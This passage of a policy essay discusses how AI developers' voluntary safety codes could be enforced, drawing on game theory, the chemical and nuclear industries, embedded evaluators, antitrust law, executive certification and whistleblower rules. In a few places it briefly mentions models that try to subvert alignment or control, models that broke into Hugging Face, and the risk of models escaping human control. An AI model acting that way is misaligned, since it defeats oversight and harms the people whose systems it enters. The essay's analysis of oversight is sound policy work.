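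The armed forces and AI developers also differ in who writes the code. Eisenhower issued the Code of Conduct on the advice of civilian officials and retired officers, who were unlikely to become prisoners of war themselves. Developers negotiate their voluntary codes or write them alone, so they help decide how demanding the codes are. The EU's code is a partial exception because independent experts drafted it.

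A chain of command has little effect on a prisoner his commanders cannot reach. The military's advantage is mostly that it can train him before capture and hold him to account after release.

Developers can roughly match the military's training by teaching their staff what their safety frameworks require and giving an internal team real authority. Accountability is harder to copy, because a company's rivals are not there to see it skip a test, and they have a reason to skip tests themselves.

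### When does breaking a code pay?

Rivalry can undermine a promise. In an invented example, two AI developers have signed the same safety code. If both keep it, each earns 10. If both break it, each earns 6, because accidents and public distrust shrink the market. If only one breaks it, that company launches first and earns 13, while the other earns 4.

| Illustration only: earnings of A, then B | B keeps the code | B breaks the code |
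|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the code** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A breaks the code** | 13, 4 | 6, 6 |

A earns 3 more by breaking the code if B keeps it, and 2 more if B breaks it too. A therefore does better by breaking the code whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both then break it and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

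The real prisoners in Hanoi were probably in a better position, because news that others were resisting gave a man more reason to resist too. In the example, a company that learns its rival is keeping the code has more reason to break it, because it would then gain 3 by doing so instead of 2.

A penalty changes A's decision if its expected cost, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than 3. If a breach has a 25 per cent chance of being detected, and detection always leads to a fine, the fine must be more than 12, which is nearly everything the lone breaker earns. If an auditor raises the chance of detection to 75 per cent, a fine of just over 4 is enough.

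Companies also deal with each other year after year, which can help enforce the code. Suppose B responds to a breach by breaking the code from then on. A gains 3 once, then loses 4 every year because it earns 6 instead of 10, so a patient company would keep its word. But B has to notice the breach, and if it retaliates, both companies are skipping safety tests. The threat is also weaker if A thinks one early launch could give it a lasting lead.

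Actual fines vary widely relative to what these companies earn. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the expected fine equals about two minutes of revenue.

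The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion if Anthropic earned as much all year as it did in that quarter. However, the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, which by the same calculation gives a maximum of about $170 million.

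Outsiders don't know what a developer would gain by skipping a particular test, so they can't tell from these figures whether either fine would deter it. But a fine equal to eight minutes of revenue seems very unlikely to be enough by itself. Bad publicity, lawsuits and departing staff may cost the developer more.

### A code without penalties in the chemical industry

Trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, according to Nash, who compared such codes in the United States. The best-studied is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989. By then, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies,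 so each company's reputation depended on how the others behaved.

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but let them choose their own targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company might have complied by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender, but a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had never expelled one when King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

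King and Lenox could test it because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. They collected reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, covering 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so that they could identify plants that were unusually dirty for their kind. In 1990, the first full year of the programme, 130 of the companies were members, rising to 160 by 1996.

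Dirtier, larger, and better-known companies were more likely to belong. Members then cleaned up no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they did so more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed characteristics of each company or plant, so they warned against concluding that membership had made things worse. They were more confident that it had not helped.

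The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, did fall by nearly half. After 1990, however, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Membership could also have protected a company after an accident, because the company could point to Responsible Care as evidence that it had taken safety seriously.

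This study explains only a small part of the variation in emissions, and it does not measure worker safety or emergency planning, which the codes also covered. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The most serious difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this with factors that affected whether a company joined but should not otherwise have affected its pollution. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this result and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counter-productive. They also cite studies of other voluntary programmes that found substantial reductions in pollution,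 and say both sides of the debate argue "with equal conviction".

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found that Responsible Care did improve members' safety, measured by accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to adopt whatever they learn from other members about preventing one. They have less reason to act on pollution, because much of the harm falls on other people.

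Some AI risks directly harm the developer, while others mostly harm outsiders. A developer suffers if thieves steal its model weights, so it may welcome a competitor's advice on how to stop them. If its model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have never been its customers.

The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. By 2002 it was answering criticism by pointing to a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it began requiring independent certification of every participant in Responsible Care, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes all have pressure from government or outside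 groups, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules.

The Accord provides for outside auditors and regular meetings, but Trump's opposition to legislation has weakened the threat of federal regulation. That threat may matter most for the companies least inclined to cooperate. *Policing pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, concluded that most chemical companies might comply voluntarily only if someone forced the free-riding minority to comply too. The signers of AI codes may be more likely to comply than the members of Responsible Care, since the early signers in 2023 seem to have been companies whose practices already fitted the promises. But they would still need some assurance about xAI, or about a Chinese developer that has signed nothing.

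### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. No law required them to, and they pay for it themselves. INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to inspect every US nuclear plant, and it gives the results to each plant's management without publishing them.

The operators had a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Around 2000 the limit was $83.9 million per reactor for each accident, payable at no more than $10 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. A company with ten reactors could have owed $839 million for an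 accident at another company's plant. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the NRC, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox summarise, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also thought its circumstances were unusual, because it had few members and regulation limited the competition between them. In addition, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish an operator that ignored INPO's advice. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

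INPO's success is harder to measure than the failure of Responsible Care. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Even those who wanted to copy INPO did not think it could work alone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, which might give its evaluations to insurers and regulators (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said the new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission's final report recommended that a peer-led body supplement better regulation (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

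AI has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. If an OpenAI model damages another company's computers, Google pays nothing and may gain some of OpenAI's customers. A law that made developers share the cost of a catastrophe would give each a reason to ask what the others were doing and to press for inspections. It might also be unfair to careful developers, who would pay for risks they could not control. Nuclear operators accepted a similar arrangement in return for a cap on their total liability.

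Rivalry would still make it harder for AI developers to share safety lessons. A nuclear plant manager could usually explain a safety improvement to another operator without losing customers to that operator, but an AI developer that explains how it caught a model misbehaving may reveal how it trained the model.

### Who checks AI developers now?

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It does not appear to inspect its members or have any way to penalise them, so it is more like Responsible Care's workshops than INPO's inspections.

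In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders who work inside a company without being employed by it in this way are called embedded evaluators or assessors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the first evaluators would come from METR, the nonprofit that had compiled the list of safety frameworks. Six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may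 tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR published the first results in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

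That is a legitimate concern, and in this case it may even serve safety, since helping competitors move faster could make the race more dangerous. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment, as they previously had to take Anthropic's. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A Marine reviewing a returned prisoner's case did not have to keep evidence from competitors, and could put it before a court.

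OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Their terms differ. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

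Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, beginning in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce writes that this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

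OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an internal-only model behaved like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

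Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the Accord, which he finds plausible because the Accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI had therefore made two promises within about two months and was measuring itself against the Accord, the less demanding of the two.

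Competition affects what the assessors can publish in both schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over the assessors' reports because they worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Their concern is understandable, but a company that can decide what counts as a secret can also withhold findings that embarrass it.

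Money is another possible source of pressure. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to models (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Transluce is not taking payment either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic, however, pays Accenture, the consulting firm it has also brought in, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

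Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for public agencies, which have a legal right to be in the bank and can order it to change what it does. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". He also points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of those companies' employees.

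Gyges goes too far if he means that METR's work is useless. An assessor that cannot give orders can still make a breach more likely to be discovered, which in the example above reduces the fine needed to deter one. It can also supply evidence to someone who does have power. If METR reported that Anthropic had skipped a test promised in its framework, California's Attorney General could ask for the records and sue under SB 53. But Anthropic could end METR's access before the next test, and the public would then know only that METR had left.

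An assessor may also have little to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits too early, because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for someone to show they are true or false. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them. This would also help with the vague wording of the 2023 commitments, since a developer would have to replace "our controls are robust" with a statement of what the controls stop and how often.

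### What may competitors lawfully agree?

The developers could agree among themselves to punish any company that breaks the code, but competition (antitrust) law makes that risky. King and Lenox cite this law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and this ban can apply to private enforcement of a code. A group of dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and their association ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unlawful, even if the copying itself was wrong.

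The signers of the White House Accord could face the same objection. One signer, Nvidia, makes the chips that most developers need. If the signers agreed that Nvidia would stop supplying any developer that failed a safety audit, the penalty would be far stronger than a $1 million fine. But a group of companies would also be cutting off a competitor's supplies, and the excluded developer could sue for three times its losses.

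An agreement among competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that engineers who bid against each other would cut corners and design unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a private association could not decide otherwise.

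An agreement to slow down would be harder still to defend. In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", meaning developing the most capable models more slowly and carefully. Competition law does little to restrict a company that decides on its own to slow down, but companies that agree not to release more capable models before a certain date are limiting what their customers can buy.

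In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. The three companies had been allowed to discuss the technology, but they also agreed on how well it should work. Their agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a pause on AI would be meant to make models safer, but AI companies would still need a legal justification for limiting competition.

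Most of what the Accord requires should be safe under antitrust law, because each signer can set up its own controls and audits without agreeing with a rival about prices or products. Signers need to take more care in the regular meetings where they set standards. They can generally compare methods of testing for biological risks, and American courts tend to accept technical standards that improve a product and leave companies free to compete. They should not discuss when they plan to release their next models.

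The President's signature does not protect competing firms from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that the scheme would not have been lawful even if officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Companies can reduce the risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved for national defence. The government used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.

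Such an approval would restore some of what a chain of command provides, because officials would have to accept the plan and supervise it. A statute would be simpler. If Congress required every developer to pass the same test before releasing a model, the companies would not have to agree among themselves, and none could gain an advantage by leaving first.

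## Could the duty rest on individuals, as it does in the armed forces?

A statute of that kind would normally put the duty on companies, whereas the Code of Conduct puts it on individuals. Its articles are in the first person, and a court-martial tries the individual soldier. The White House Accord makes "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, but if OpenAI hires no auditor, the broken promise is the company's rather than his.

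Shareholders pay a company's fines, and nobody can imprison a company. By the time a regulator acts, the manager who decided to skip a test may have collected a bonus for launching on time and moved to a competitor.

### Discipline inside the company

Every developer already has something like a chain of command. The company can write its safety framework into employment contracts, tie bonuses to compliance, and dismiss an engineer who releases a model without the required test. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can usually dismiss them without proving misconduct, which is much quicker than a court-martial.

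A company's hierarchy enforces what the people at the top want. A colonel cannot release his men from the Code of Conduct, because the President issued it, and the UCMJ binds the colonel too. A chief executive who wants to launch before a rival can tell the staff to skip the test, and nobody below can discipline him for it. Internal discipline should therefore work fairly well against a careless engineer but badly when executives decide to cut corners to launch first.

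The board has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it may not be able to enforce the decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned to the job within a week.

### Executives who sign for their companies

Congress dealt with a similar problem after the energy company Enron, which had falsified its accounts, collapsed in 2001. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify that they have read each financial report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have set up and checked internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the offence is wilful.

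Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under this law. He ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud. Scrushy said that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. His signature showed that he was responsible for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew about the fraud.

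An AI developer's chief executive could similarly certify, before each release, that the company had run every test its framework promised. In the earlier example of the skipped biological test, he would have to delay the launch, admit the omission or sign a false statement. Managers would probably have to sign statements to him first, as finance staff often do, and one of them might refuse. The certificate would mean little, though, if the framework promised only "robust" testing, and AI developers have nothing comparable to the detailed standards for what a company's accounts must show.

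California nearly imposed a duty of this kind on individual executives. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier draft treated a false statement as perjury, but legislators removed that provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require an executive's signature.

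New York's financial regulator requires a type of certification that might suit AI better. Each year, a bank's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign either a statement that the bank materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules or an acknowledgement of where it fell short and when it will fix the problem. This lets an executive sign truthfully even if the bank did not comply.

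### Senior managers in British finance

Britain made bankers personally accountable after the 2008 financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that senior people had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The resulting Senior Managers & Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and expanded to most other financial firms in December 2019.

A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job and must have a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Below this level, firms must certify every year that certain staff are fit for their jobs. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, describes these staff as people who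 could still cause significant harm to consumers or markets.

The case closest to AI involved Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready. An AI executive who approved a launch without checking the safety tests would be in much the same position.

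Such cases are rare. In its early years, the regime produced 34 investigations and only one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. The best-known early penalty was for Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a man the bank had hired. One of the FCA's later cases was also against Staley, whom it fined in 2025 for not being open with it about his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

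One successful case in almost five years could mean that managers became more careful, or that they had little to fear. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But those firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime. The survey is better evidence that firms changed their procedures than that they became safer.

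The British government now wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust" (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*). HM Treasury plans to remove the yearly certification of less senior staff from statute, let the regulators design something lighter, and cut the number of senior roles that need advance approval. After ten years of the regime, the government thinks much of the paperwork is unnecessary but still wants named people at the top to answer for their areas.

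American AI developers have no regulator that could approve or ban their managers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should assign responsibility for each risk. This resembles the British statements, but the European Commission can fine only the company.

### Licences to practise

Doctors and structural engineers answer to licensing boards as well as to their employers. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Their connections were far too weak, and the engineer who had put his seal on the drawings blamed the steel fabricator for changing the design. Missouri revoked his licence and the project engineer's, and a state appeal court upheld the decision because an engineer who seals a plan cannot pass responsibility for it to someone else.

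A licence could help an AI researcher resist pressure from managers. A licensed engineer can tell her manager that signing off an unsafe design would end her career, and the manager cannot ask an unlicensed employee to sign instead. Software engineers mostly lack this protection. A national body for American engineering licences began offering a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers did not require the licence, so few people had a reason to get one.

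The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought too little was known about how to produce reliable software for a licence to assure the public of anything. That objection is stronger for AI safety, where researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model would try to escape human control. A licensing board could more easily punish dishonesty, such as reporting a test that nobody had run.

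### Reporting from the inside

After Vietnam, the Defense Review Committee wanted debriefers to tell every returned prisoner that he must report violations he knew about. SB 53 does not require a developer's employees to report anything, but it protects some of those who do. What they may report depends on their job, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

| Who | What they may report | To whom |
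|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A suspected violation of the law, including a breach of the developer's own framework | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it |
| A "covered employee" | Also a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct it |
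| A contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing under these rules | Nobody |

In the skipped-test example, any employee could safely tell California's Attorney General, because the company promised the test in its framework and breaking that promise violates SB 53. If the framework had never mentioned the test, only a covered employee could safely report the danger. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean a few people on the safety team or everyone who works on information security, and no court has settled which.

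The covered employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger reached SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Few people could confidently judge that about a model nobody had tested. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and can protect someone who warns that one person is in serious danger.

Developers often hire contractors to attack a model and find its weaknesses, so leaving contractors out of the whistleblower protections is a serious gap. Legislators removed them from the bill late in its passage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of September 2025. The removal was one of the changes behind the headline *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The METR researchers working inside Anthropic are not its employees either, so these provisions would not protect them from retaliation.

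Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must give the person who reported a monthly update and send the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must give staff written notice of their rights each year and have them acknowledge it. So a board would find it hard to claim it did not know about a warning made through this channel.

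An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This could matter in a case like the one that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. However, her concerns included child safety, which is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would have needed to report a violation of some law to be protected. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

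In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would provide broader protection. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and an employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill went to a Senate committee, which had taken no further action by June 2026.

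That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but included contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because it protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken a law. In October three House members introduced a wider bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

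### Who would take the blame?

An employee can resign, whereas a soldier who leaves without permission commits an offence. A personal duty might therefore drive careful people out of the jobs where developers most need them. But someone who resigns remains responsible for what they have already done. Abarca, for example, had left TSB when the regulator fined him. The right to resign also lets staff avoid carrying out a decision they think is dangerous. A company can make leaving expensive, though. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

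Shares also give staff a reason to keep quiet while they stay, because a scandal or a delayed launch could lower the price. The Securities and Exchange Commission offsets this in financial cases by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. Similar rewards under California's SB 53 would require much larger fines. The maximum is now $1 million for one violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be $300,000, well below what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Regulators could also require developers to defer executives' bonuses for several years and withhold them if misconduct came to light, as British banks must.

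The most serious objection is that the wrong people may be punished. Accusations often fall on junior people. Eight of the ten former prisoners accused in 1973 were enlisted men. Similarly, when the SEC sued SolarWinds over its security claims, it also sued Timothy Brown, the company's security chief, but not the chief executive, who had more power over the budget. If AI laws made safety staff personally liable, a company could appoint a head of safety with no power to stop a launch and blame that person afterwards.

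There is a good case for putting the duty on the people who can stop a launch. American food law already puts a similar duty on executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure it was done. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. Park was fined only $250, and convicting someone who may not have known about a violation is harder to justify when the penalty is prison. For AI, a civil fine that the company may not reimburse, or a ban from senior jobs, might work better.

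Directors already have a limited duty to supervise under the law of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued the directors, who had no system for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. The board committees in the White House Accord would make it harder for directors of AI companies to claim that nobody had told them about a problem. But shareholders usually have to show that the directors acted in bad faith. They also sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its product hurt.

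Current federal proposals would mostly place duties on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills, all of which would regulate developers. The July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, set civil penalties for developers and did not make any executive responsible for certifying compliance (Office of Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It did make wilful violation of an emergency order a crime, which might apply to a person who told staff to ignore the order.

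Personal liability could make executives cautious in unhelpful ways, such as approving only vague frameworks or asking not to see bad test results. A duty to take reasonable steps partly addresses this, because an executive who avoids learning about problems has not taken reasonable steps. It would also give him a selfish reason to welcome an engineer's warning, since he could lose his job over a problem he should have known about.
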